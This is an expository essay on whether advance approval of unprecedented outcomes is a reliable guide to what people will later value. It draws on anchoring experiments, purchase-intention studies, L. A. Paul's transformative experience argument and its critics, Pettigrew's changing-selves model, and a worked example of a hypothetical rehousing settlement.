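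The correction that works best for ordinary forecasts is a rating from a surrogate, someone who has already had the experience. Nobody has experienced an unprecedented outcome, so this correction is unavailable where the evaluator has the least experience to go on. People who know single features of the settlement, such as communal meals, can't fill the gap, because their ratings would miss how the features combine. A surrogate's rating covers the whole experience, including whatever the description left out. An AI system could write a vivid account of a resident's day, but this would only be a longer description, like the profile that helped the women less than a surrogate's single rating did.

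### Prices for an unpleasant noise

Trying something oneself may not be enough to solve the problem, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They played 132 people a 30-second, high-pitched scream over headphones. They then asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. They did not ask a third group this question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the same noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, going through all three durations three times.

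The payments were real. A computer drew a random price each time, and if it was higher than the price the person had named, the person heard the noise and received the computer's price. Naming a false minimum could only make the person miss a payment they would have accepted or hear the noise for too little. Yet people who had first considered 50 cents asked for 59.60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.82, and the gap didn't close over the nine trials. A number that influences later answers in this way is called an anchor.

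Within each group, people asked for more money to hear longer noises, with overall averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three durations. The ratios between a person's prices were about the same whichever anchor they had seen. The researchers call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people respond consistently to differences between options, but the level they start from is arbitrary.

People may have taken the anchor as a hint about the noise, such as a risk to their hearing, so in another experiment 90 students made their own anchors from the first three digits of their social security numbers. For example, 678 became $6.78. The noises and payments were ten times larger. Students with below-median numbers asked for an average of $3.55, and those with above-median numbers $5.76.

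A market didn't correct the prices either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid to hear the noise. The three lowest bidders in each round listened to it and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Their average bids were:

| Anchor | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| $1.00 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

Students could see one another's bids, and everyone in the room had started from the same anchor. Bids became more alike within each group, but they still differed between groups with different anchors.

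The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment for a 2014 paper and found that the anchor had a much weaker effect.

### Why consistency is weak evidence

Someone checking whether an evaluator has settled preferences will usually look for consistency. The evaluator should prefer more of a good thing to less, and should prefer A to C after choosing A over B and B over C. The noise experiments show how a person can pass such tests without having a settled view. Write the price that a person asks for a noise of duration d as:

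price(d) = k × g(d)

The function g grows with duration and is similar for everyone, while the anchor influences k. Comparing one person's prices for two durations cancels k, so the prices look equally consistent for any positive k. But whether someone accepts or refuses an offer depends on k. If someone had offered bidders $1 to listen to 30 seconds of noise, the average bidder with the 10-cent anchor would have accepted, while the average bidder with the $1 anchor would have refused.

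To approve a proposal, an evaluator also has to judge whether the outcome is good enough in absolute terms to go ahead. Suppose planners ask people what rent reduction they would want before moving into the settlement, and mention $100 a month as an example. The answers may rise consistently with the length of the stay and still be several times higher than if the planners had mentioned $20. To detect this, the planners could give different people different starting figures and see whether the answers agree. Asking the same person more questions would mostly show that they remember their earlier answers.

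Ranking options against one another avoids some of the problem. When students in the social security experiment ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their anchors had no detectable effect on its rank. But anchors can affect comparisons too. In an experiment without prices, 59 people first considered whether they would prefer a drink of vinegar and Gatorade or listening to the noise, for one minute in one group and three minutes in the other. The one-minute group later chose the noise over the drink for up to 82 seconds on average, and the three-minute group did so for up to 162 seconds.

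A later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. For these people, an anchor could determine whether the experience seemed good or bad, as well as the price they put on it.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

Ariely and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, then treat their first answer as a precedent. In one experiment, people heard three different noises, each paired with a different anchor price. The first anchor influenced the price people set for the third noise more than the most recent anchor did.

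The economist Charles Plott proposed a more optimistic view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them by choosing repeatedly with real incentives and seeing the results. Early choices may be erratic from inexperience, but with practice they should come closer to what the person wants.

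If people discover their preferences, practice should bring together the answers of those who start from different anchors, but if they construct their preferences, the answers can stay apart however orderly they become. The noise experiments favour construction, since the groups didn't converge over nine rounds with real money. Prices did fall between the first and second time through the durations, so people were adjusting to something, but the groups' prices fell together without converging.

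A defender of Plott could reply that 25 minutes of pricing a noise is very little practice. People are rarely paid to listen to screams, and the participants got no sign in the laboratory that a price was wrong. Someone who takes a badly paid job finds out every day whether the pay is worth it and can compare it with other jobs. This seems a fair objection to extending the results to years of ordinary life, but it doesn't defend the first answer.

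On either view, people's advance approval of an unprecedented outcome is a poor guide to their settled preferences, because they have had no practice or have no settled preferences to report. If Plott is right, residents who joined the settlement with different expectations should later judge it less by those expectations and more by what living there is like. If preferences instead stay constructed, residents' verdicts after five years may still depend partly on how somebody introduced the plan. The reliability test adopted earlier would then partly measure the lasting effect of that introduction.

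### Intentions to buy really new products

Companies often ask people whether they would buy an unfamiliar product, and can later check who did. The marketing researcher Steve Hoeffler argued in 2003 that "really new" products differ from improved versions of existing ones in four ways. They let people do things they couldn't easily do before, but people have to change their behaviour to benefit. People are also less certain what the benefits will be and how to weigh them against the drawbacks.

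Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, combined these four features into a newness score from 4 to 20 and applied it to 28 entertainment and communication products. In 2004, people who intended to buy the products rated flat-screen televisions the least new (8.87) and blogging services the newest (11.77). Among 2,692 members of an online panel, those who didn't yet have a product were more than four times as likely to plan to get the least new products within six months as the newest.

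People also carried out fewer of their plans for newer products. Four months after stating their intentions, 620 panel members reported on 1,738 of them. In Alexander's model, an estimated 28–37% had followed through for flat-screen televisions, compared with 13–19% for blogging services. Newness had no detectable effect on whether people acted within the first month, but in later months people became more likely to get the familiar products and less likely to get the newest.

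The finding is weaker in a stricter analysis that counts each product, rather than each intention, as one data point. In that analysis, newness reliably predicted follow-through only after Alexander controlled for price and for how many people already owned the product.

Alexander's main explanation is that people think about distant events in terms of their benefits and about near ones in terms of their practical costs. Suppose a familiar product has benefits worth 1 and costs of 1, while a really new one has benefits worth 2 and costs of 3. If people give benefits double weight when the purchase is far off, the two products look equally good:

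- **Familiar product:** 2 × 1 − 1 = 1
- **Really new product:** 2 × 2 − 3 = 1

If costs get the double weight when it is time to pay, the familiar product falls to 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 and the new one to 2 − 2 × 3 = −4. This would explain why people abandon more plans to buy new products, but it wrongly predicts that follow-through also falls over time for familiar ones. A further study suggested other influences. MBA students had thought less about where and when they would get the newer products, and they came across less new information about them in the following weeks. Some people may have forgotten their plans without changing their minds about what the product was worth.

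Even blogging had been tried by 2004. About 6% of the panel already did it, and others could have asked them about it. Its score was also close to the middle of the scale, so these figures can't show how far approval and later action would diverge for something like the settlement.

A shopper who says yes in a survey can still decide against the product in the shop. An evaluator who authorises a settlement may have no second decision, so the settlement may be built because of enthusiasm that would have faded before a purchase. Asking the evaluator to imagine moving in next week might bring the practical difficulties to mind sooner, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Alexander also describes research with John Lynch and a colleague named Wang, in which even people within a week of getting a new device predicted their initial use of it less accurately if it was really new.

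## Whether an experience nobody has had can be valued in advance

The psychological studies show that people often misjudge how they will feel about something new, but not whether thinking more carefully could help. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that for some experiences it can't, because people who haven't had them have no rational basis for deciding how good they would be. Her main example is whether to have a first child. An evaluator considering an unprecedented outcome faces a similar choice, but can't talk to anyone who has experienced it, as a prospective parent can.

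### Paul's argument

Paul starts from the usual account of rational choice, in which a person works out the expected value of each option and picks the highest. She allows that ordinary people can only do this roughly. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least approximate values for the outcomes of each option.
2. The value of some outcomes depends largely on what it is like to live through them.
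3. People can find out what a radically new kind of experience is like only by having it.
4. Someone who doesn't know what such an outcome is like has no rational basis for giving it a value.
5. Therefore nobody can rationally choose or refuse such an outcome on the basis of what it would be like.

Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the science of colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it.

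Before Mary leaves the room, she doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much. Paul concludes that Mary can't put a value on seeing red.

Paul thinks people considering a first child are in the same position. They have never seen and touched their own newborn, and looking after a niece doesn't produce the hormonal changes that new parents go through. They may feel joy when the child arrives, or despair, as many parents with postnatal depression do. Some will guess correctly how good parenthood will be for them, but in Paul's view a lucky guess doesn't make the choice rational.

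Paul's argument applies equally to people who decide against having a child because they are sure they would dislike it, since they too are relying on a value they can't know. If Paul is right, an evaluator can't treat rejection as the rational default when the reason for rejecting a proposal is how life under it would feel.

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under the maximin rule, for example, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that people still need to know how bad each option's worst outcome is. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes but doesn't know how strong either reaction would be.

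### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul does not conclude that all such choices must be irrational. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, however it turns out. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes people who choose parenthood in this way as choosing to find out who they will become, and those who decline as choosing to keep their present lives and values. Neither group needs to know in advance how good parenthood would be.

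In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen objects that discovery is worth too little to decide such a choice. In his example, finding out what it is like to have a child is worth 10 units, and finding out what it is like to remain childless is worth 5. Each choice brings one discovery and rules out the other, so the net value of discovery is 10 − 5 = 5 for having the child and 5 − 10 = −5 for remaining childless. But the experience of being a parent might be worth anything from −100 to 100, so someone who decides on the basis of discovery alone ignores most of what is at stake.

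The survey by Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, also finds a problem with how discovery fits into Paul's own argument. If the value of discovery comes from how the new experience feels, people can't know it in advance. If it comes from something else, such as having a broader range of experience, Paul has to explain why the unknown feeling couldn't outweigh it. The value of discovery is also little help in deciding between two new ways of life, since both would bring discoveries. *Choosing to be changed* adds that people who choose only for the sake of discovery overlook their moral reasons and the identity they already have.

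Discovery seems a good enough reason to taste an unfamiliar fruit, because little is lost if it tastes bad. It is a much weaker reason to approve the settlement with no permanent households, because the evaluator would be choosing mostly for the three hundred residents, some of them children who had no say.

### Do values need evidence?

Standard decision theory requires less than Paul's first premise suggests. As Friedman (2015) points out in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, the theory requires people to act on their preferences and degrees of belief as long as these are coherent, wherever the preferences came from. It implies that someone who strongly prefers having a child should have one, other things being equal. Paul adds the requirement that preferences rest on information about the outcomes.

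Friedman nevertheless finds the requirement plausible. Suppose an ice-cream maker introduces two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander. Someone could prefer one to the other without knowing what is in either, but something seems wrong with that preference.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, worry that the argument would undermine nearly every practical decision, because almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience. Accepting a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so a person who couldn't put a value on parenthood couldn't calculate the expected value of the date either.

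This is a good reason to look for a mistake in one of the other premises. But dropping the demand for evidence would not help with approval, because an evaluator with coherent but uninformed preferences might satisfy standard decision theory and still approve a settlement that its residents came to regret.

### Does the feeling carry the value?

Kauppinen disputes how much the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to experience. He argues that an experience, considered only as an experience, is good to the extent that it contributes to happiness, so people don't need to know its exact character to value it in advance. He has little idea what it is like to eat durian, a tropical fruit, but he knows it will be less horrible than having a tooth pulled and less enjoyable than winning a Nobel Prize.

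He also thinks that achievement, close relationships and a meaningful life usually matter more in major decisions than how those decisions feel. The painter Paul Gauguin left his family and moved to Tahiti. He couldn't have known what living there would be like, but he could have known that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one. He already had the valuation, and needed a prediction of which choice was more likely to make him a great artist.

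Paul replies that the feeling of having a child could be so good or so bad that nothing else matters. She accepts that other considerations can outweigh an unknown experience when little is at stake. If the Australian tourist industry paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they could rationally accept without knowing how it tastes. She thinks the experience of having a child is much more likely to outweigh everything else.

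Kauppinen answers by citing research on affective forecasting, which suggests that people adapt to most events sooner than they expect. On his view, people's long-run happiness will probably be about the same whatever they choose, except where the result is predictably terrible. This is a weak basis for approving unprecedented outcomes, such as having one's household regrouped every few months, because researchers measured adaptation only to events that people had already been through.

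### Similar experiences and imagination

Many philosophers think that people can know a good deal about an experience before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several arguments for this view. Harman argues that people can get some evidence about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Krishnamurthy argues more generally that similar experiences can teach people what having a child is like. Sharadin starts with facts about parenthood that aren't feelings, such as having less money and sleep. Many people without children already know what those are like.

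Dougherty and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Vegemite. A person who hears that it is intensely salty and savoury can compare it to soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If all of those disgusted them, they have reason to think Vegemite probably will too, even though they don't know exactly how it tastes.

Paul replies to Harman that someone with sufficiently similar experience may already know what it is like to be a parent. For that person, having a child would not be epistemically transformative. Her argument still holds, but its scope is narrower, since the same outcome can be transformative for one person and not for another. She also doubts that the experiences usually compared to parenthood are similar enough, because people can dislike other people's children and love their own.

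Friedman distinguishes between knowing exactly what an experience is like and knowing something about it. People who have never been attacked by a shark don't know exactly what it is like, but they can rationally prefer to avoid it. A particular person might find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously when deciding whether to swim. If partial knowledge is enough here, Paul needs to explain why it isn't enough for parenthood.

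*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that if knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, Paul's argument may rely on two senses of "knowing what it is like". Someone who hasn't had the experience lacks full knowledge of what it is like, but a lesser degree might be enough to judge its value.

Whether partial knowledge is enough seems to depend on which part is missing. People know about the extreme pain in the shark example, and that is enough to judge the experience. In the settlement example, they don't know what it would be like for a child to change households several times a year, which could decide whether the whole arrangement was good.

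Imagination might partly make up for a lack of experience. Kind (2020) argues in *What Imagination Teaches* that skilled imaginers can sometimes reach experiences radically different from any they have had, using a technique she calls imaginative scaffolding. A person might start from an evening of babysitting and gradually build up to imagining looking after a child every day. On this view, new experiences differ in how hard they are to imagine, and few are completely out of reach.

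Arpaly agrees that the obstacle is practical but has less faith in people's imaginations. People leave out details that haven't occurred to them. Few would think that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. People also overrate their ability to imagine things and so ignore those who know better, as when a family doesn't believe a relative's account of depression.

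Paul agrees that people can improve their imaginations, but she doubts they can get very far. She suggests trying to tell a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that appeals to similarity and imagination are least convincing when someone gains or loses a sense such as sight, since nothing in their past seems relevantly similar.

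### Learning how good something is from other people

Dougherty and colleagues mainly object that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. They imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have been inside, all say they greatly valued the experience, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would be rational for her to go in.

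Behaviour can provide similar evidence. A dog that races along a beach, wags its tail and chases a seagull is plainly enjoying itself, although nobody watching knows what it is like to be a dog.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepts in correspondence that a person can rationally rely on testimony in a case like the Mystery Closet. She thinks the problem arises when people's reactions to the same experience vary widely. In her 2019 reply, she also says that expert advice can tell a person the value of an experience but can't give them an understanding of it. A man who has been blind from birth might learn from others that green would be his favourite colour if surgery gave him sight, but he still wouldn't know what green looks like. He could also lose some of his skill at getting around, and his relationships could change. Paul thinks he needs to understand the new life to see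 why it would be worth those sacrifices.

In her original article, Paul also concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could use them to make a rational choice. But she says the duplicate probably couldn't teach you what having a child is like. This suggests that the fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because you would know the experience's value without knowing what it is like. Ordinary testimony is less useful than the duplicate's because other people differ from you.

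Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to allow for those differences. He treats people's own future reactions as one more fact about the world that they are unsure of. Instead of giving an outcome o a single value, they list the values it might turn out to have for them, u₁(o), u₂(o) and so on, and give each a probability p. If the outcome is certain to follow from the choice, its expected value is:

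p₁ × u₁(o) + p₂ × u₂(o) + … + pₙ × uₙ(o)

Suppose that in a large random sample of people from your population, 70% value being a parent highly and 30% value it little. With no other evidence, you might reasonably think there is a 70% chance that you would value it highly. If you then learned that everyone in the sample had completely different tastes from yours in other matters, you would give up that estimate.

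Pettigrew uses this last point to answer Paul's worry about authenticity. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of statistics about other people. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings seem to play no part in the decision. Pettigrew replies that people who use statistics this way are trying to find out about themselves, and would stop using them if they had reason to think that the people surveyed were unlike them.

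Authenticity matters less when an evaluator decides for others. A planner can approve the settlement because of good evidence that the residents would thrive without being untrue to anyone, and would be doing the job badly if they ignored that evidence and relied on their own imagination. For this kind of approval, access to evidence about the value matters most.

Even with plenty of testimony, people may not know which figures apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry illustrates this problem, which Moss raised, with childbirth. Suppose that 50% of people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one, or isn't sure whether they will, can't conclude that they have a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous, because they can't rule out belonging to the exceptional group. With a transformative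 experience, people may not even know which of their traits would make them exceptional.

Applying statistics to an individual always carries some risk of this kind, as when a doctor estimates how likely a drug is to work for a particular patient. The figures can still be useful, but the risk can leave people unable to narrow the probability to a single number.

### A worked example

Suppose that keeping things as they are is worth 2. A new option will be worth 10 if it goes well and −4 if it goes badly. If p is the probability that it goes well, its expected value is:

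10 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 14p − 4

At even odds the new option is worth 3, so it beats the present arrangement. The two are equal when p is 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Probability that the new option goes well | Expected value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.6 | Keep things as they are |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | Keep things as they are |
| 0.43 | 2.0 | Equal |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | New option |
| 0.60 | 4.4 | New option |

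The evidence may not support a single probability. Dougherty and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers, though not Elga, think that in such cases a rational person should hold a range of probabilities.

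If the evidence only supports a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the new option is worth somewhere between 0.2 and 4.4. The present arrangement is worth 2, which falls inside that range, so the range doesn't settle which is better. Two evaluators with the same evidence can then choose differently solely because they treat uncertainty differently. One who judges options by the lowest value in their range will keep the present arrangement, while one who uses the middle of the probability range, 0.45, will value the new option at 2.3 and choose it.

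Moss's point can matter just as much. If the general figure is 0.5 but the people affected belong to a group for whom it is 0.1, the value falls from 3 to −2.6 and the decision changes.

The value of discovery makes only a modest difference. If finding out what the new option is like is worth 1, the new option is the better choice above a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.43. A probability range of 0.3 to 0.6 still leaves the comparison unsettled.

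Dougherty and colleagues conclude that the problem with decisions about new experiences, as with the toothpaste, is thin or confusing evidence. This seems right about the probabilities, but Paul could still ask where the 10 and the −4 came from, since the evaluator may not know how good success or how bad failure would be. Suppose success could be worth from 5 to 15, and failure from −2 to −10. Even if the odds are exactly even, the new option is worth between −2.5 and 6.5. If the probability of success could also be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the option is worth between −5.5 and 8.2. The evaluator can represent all of this uncertainty with Pettigrew's method, but needs evidence to reduce it.

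### When nobody has had the experience

The replies to Paul that rely on other people's reports fail when nobody has had the experience. Without its thousands of satisfied visitors, the Mystery Closet would have only an advertisement to recommend it. Watching people's behaviour fails for the same reason.

Paul's argument is stronger when nobody has had the experience. Her critics seem to be right that people can learn an experience's value second-hand when they can ask those who have had it, such as parents or former patients. Nobody has experienced an unprecedented outcome, so an evaluator is much closer to Mary's position. Paul herself mentions the possibility of creating an AI that could surpass anything a human could do as a case where we know there is much we don't know.

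Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But researchers can check such predictions only after someone has had the experience, and most of the outcomes they study are probably new to the participants but familiar to others. Participants could have drawn on years of hearing what those outcomes were like, so the result doesn't show how well people would predict their feelings about an outcome that nobody had described.

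Pettigrew's calculation still works, but without a survey the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from similar experiences. This evidence weakens gradually as the outcome becomes less familiar. For the settlement's newest feature, the closest cases may be children in boarding schools and foster care, who know something about changing households but haven't lived where every household is temporary. If this evidence narrows the probability of success only to between 0.2 and 0.8, the new option in the example is worth between −1.2 and 7.2.

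Similar cases also don't show how features combine. Communal meals might be pleasant among people who have known each other for years and awkward among people who will be separated in a month. There might be almost nothing to compare with a sense that no human has had.

People can also leave out something important when they imagine an experience. Any parent can remind a prospective parent about the sleepless nights, but there is no former resident to tell an evaluator what is missing from an imagined day in the settlement. Several evaluators might agree about what life there would be like because they all forgot the same thing.

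There are no frequencies until the first reports come in, and Moss's problem would appear then. The first residents would probably be volunteers who liked the idea of changing households, so their reactions might be a poor guide to how other people would feel.

Paul's argument is much weaker against outcomes that people value for their measurable effects, such as the radio-frequency chip, where the evaluator only has to predict performance. Kauppinen's reply works best for proposals like this, where people already know why they want the result.

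Choosing an unfamiliar outcome can also be rational when the present is bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes McKinnon's argument that the decision to transition gender can be rational even for someone who doesn't know exactly what it will be like, because many trans people suffer from severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide. In the worked example, if the present arrangement were worth −5 instead of 2, the new option would be better whatever its probability of success, since even its failure is worth −4. This reasoning requires some confidence about how bad failure could be, but not about what success would feel like.

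Most unfamiliar ways of life are mixed cases. Forecasts can be bad enough to rule out a plan like the settlement before anyone has lived there, but good forecasts give less support for approving it, because residents could be healthy and financially secure and still find it unbearable to lose their household every few months.

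## Outcomes that change what people want

An evaluator could know exactly what living with an outcome would be like and still not know whether to approve it, because the outcome may change the values people judge it by. Philosophers use the term "personal transformation" for an experience changing a person's core preferences or point of view. For example, someone might oppose moving into communal housing because they correctly predict that they would stop missing privacy, then be glad of that change after ten years there. Neither judgement contains a factual mistake, so a better forecast wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

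The settlement with no permanent households is a useful test case. Suppose a town council has to demolish a tower block and rehouse its 300 tenants, either in the settlement or in ordinary flats. The tenants read an accurate description of the settlement, and 210 of them vote against it. The council builds it anyway. Ten years later, 200 of the tenants still live there, and 160 of them say they are glad the council went ahead.

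### Decisions too big for decision theory

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Some decisions are too small for the theory, such as choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes, where a shopper has nothing to deliberate about and just takes one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Big decisions are hard to reverse, and they change the beliefs and desires people would use to make them.

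Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring too, and was happy. Before the birth he didn't want to have a boring father's preferences, but afterwards he approved of having them. She asked how anyone could judge his choice: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Calculating an expected value requires one set of preferences, and this man had two conflicting sets. She concluded that people in his position can only make a leap of faith, though they can sometimes make it smaller, as couples do by living together before they marry.

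Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks the ordinary theory can account for these choices. People can choose by their present preferences after considering what they expect to want later, and their present values determine how they use that forecast. Someone who doesn't want children may learn that many reluctant parents came to love parenthood, and may want a child more as a result. Someone else may expect to be a miserable parent who pretends otherwise, and want a child less.

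This gives the tenants a usable rule, but it makes their present values decisive. A tenant who hears that she will stop missing her privacy could find this reassuring or take it as a warning about how living there would change her.

### Policies that people approve once they have adapted

Governments face the same problem when they try to influence choices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which steer people towards an option without removing the others, as when a cafeteria lists healthy dishes first. They assess a nudge afterwards by whether it made people better off "as judged by themselves". This is very similar to the standard of reliability used so far, which compares approval with what informed people conclude after living with an outcome.

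The test works well when a nudge helps people get what they already know they want, or gives them self-control they lack. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates these cases from those where people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or where the nudge itself produces the later preference. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health plan automatically enrols her in its cheapest cover. She prefers that cover and has no interest in switching. If she had started with a different plan, she would have been equally content with that one.

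Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, if the different goods involved can be compared at all.

The tenants could easily be in this position. Suppose researchers could compare ten years in each kind of home and found these values on a scale from 0 to 100:

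| Where people spent the ten years | Value they give the settlement | Value they give ordinary flats |
|---|---|---|
| The settlement | 80 | 30 |
| Ordinary flats | 20 | 60 |

Each group prefers the home it got. A survey of the settlement alone would make the council's decision look right, but the council could have got equally favourable results if it had built flats.

Asking people both before and after, and approving only what they favour both times, can still leave them with a life they value much less. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a person without children who values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. After adopting, they value being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. They prefer parenthood both times, yet adopting has taken them from a life they valued at about 120 to one they value at 12. So even when the old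 and new outlooks agree on which option is better, the evaluator still has to ask how good the life is for the person living it.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew wrote a book on this problem, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child himself. He proposes that people treat themselves as a collective whose members have different values at different times. Whoever is deciding now acts on behalf of all of them, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average of how much each self, past, present and future, values the life that contains it:

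V(outcome) = w₁ × u₁(outcome) + w₂ × u₂(outcome) + …

The weights w add up to 1. Pettigrew thinks people must normally give every self some weight, though they can ignore one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to the future selves the decision will affect most. Beyond that, they are free to favour their present self.

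In the adoption example, suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight. Becoming a parent is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining child-free, so the method avoids the mistake. Suppose instead that the person values parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, and remaining child-free at 12 throughout. Parenthood is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so adopting is better even though the person doesn't yet want to.

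For a tenant with the values in the table above, flats are worth 60 throughout. If w is the weight on the later selves who have come to like the settlement, the settlement is worth:

20 × (1 − w) + 80 × w = 20 + 60w

The settlement is the better choice only if w is more than two-thirds. Suppose a tenant moves in at 30, has the new values from 40, and dies at 80. If every year of life counts equally, the tenant holds the new values for 40 years out of 80, so w is 0.5 and the settlement scores 50. If only the years after the move count, w is 40/50, or 0.8, and the settlement scores 68. Whether the tenant should accept therefore depends on whether the years before the move count, and Pettigrew's rules allow either answer.

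The method also requires a person's scores at different times to be on the same scale. If an 80 from a contented resident means only what a 50 meant to the same person at 30, the score of 68 falls to 44 and the flats score higher again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul raises this objection, and that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. This seems less damaging for a council, which is already choosing for other people.

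### Choices that create their own reasons

All these approaches assume that people are transformed after the choice, by what they go on to experience. Chang argues that some choices change people in the act of choosing. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a luxurious life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. By committing herself to that work, the surgeon gives herself reasons she did not have before, and so becomes a different sort of person before she treats any patients there.

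If choosing something always created a reason for it, people could justify any choice just by making it. Chang therefore ranks reasons that people create by commitment below the reasons they already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that commitment can decide a matter only when the existing reasons don't.

On Chang's view, how the settlement begins matters as well as what happens there. If some of the ninety tenants who did not vote against it committed themselves to the project, they may have had reasons to make it work that the other 210 lacked. The council can't give tenants those reasons by being enthusiastic, because nobody can make this kind of commitment for someone else. Chang's account is controversial because many philosophers deny that the will can create reasons.

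### When a later endorsement counts

The 160 contented residents are evidence of something, but how much depends on how they came to be content. Their endorsement should count for more if:

- they can say what they learned. A parent who feared that regrouping would leave her son friendless, and then watched him keep close friends through thirty regroupings, has found out something that she could not have known when she voted.
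- they were free to leave. Someone who stays despite having savings and the offer of a flat is better evidence than someone with nowhere else to go.
- nobody manipulated them, for instance by hiding bad news or punishing complaints.
- they endorse the change in themselves. Researchers could show residents their own objections from ten years earlier and ask whether they are glad to have stopped caring about those things.

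It should count for less if:

- they have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if people have shaped it to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Asking residents whether they would choose the settlement for a friend who had other options could help to detect this.
- they have lost their alternatives. After ten years of shared money nobody may have a deposit for a flat, and old neighbours will have scattered. A resident can truthfully prefer the settlement to what is now available and still have been better off in the flats.

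No single item on these lists is decisive. The boring father endorsed the change in himself, but only after he had changed, and a drug that altered people's values could also make them approve of the alteration. When residents are free to leave, the answers of those who stay are more informative, but the group is less typical of the original population. Of the 200 who stayed, 160 (80%) are glad that the council built the place, but they make up only 53% of the original 300. If 20 of the 100 who left are also glad, the total is 180, or 60%.

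### Earlier or later?

The best argument for the earlier verdict is that the council's plan would change the tenants' lives, and they understood it and said no. If later gratitude could excuse overriding them, anyone able to change people's values thoroughly enough could justify almost anything. People can also have good reason to distrust what they will come to want. Chang discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day be rich and expects to become conservative. He draws up a contract to give his wealth to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it. He regards his older self as corrupted, and no argument from that self for keeping the money would change his mind.

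Defenders of the later verdict can argue that residents now know what the life is like, whereas the voters had only read about it. The voters also learned their preferences, by growing up in private households and coming to value what those households offer. Calling only the later preference adaptive assumes that living in an ordinary flat doesn't affect people's values. Universities also aim to change what students value, and that would be an odd reason to ignore graduates' opinions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Morton's worry that students at elite institutions can arrive with no wish to protect the elite and graduate with an interest in doing so.

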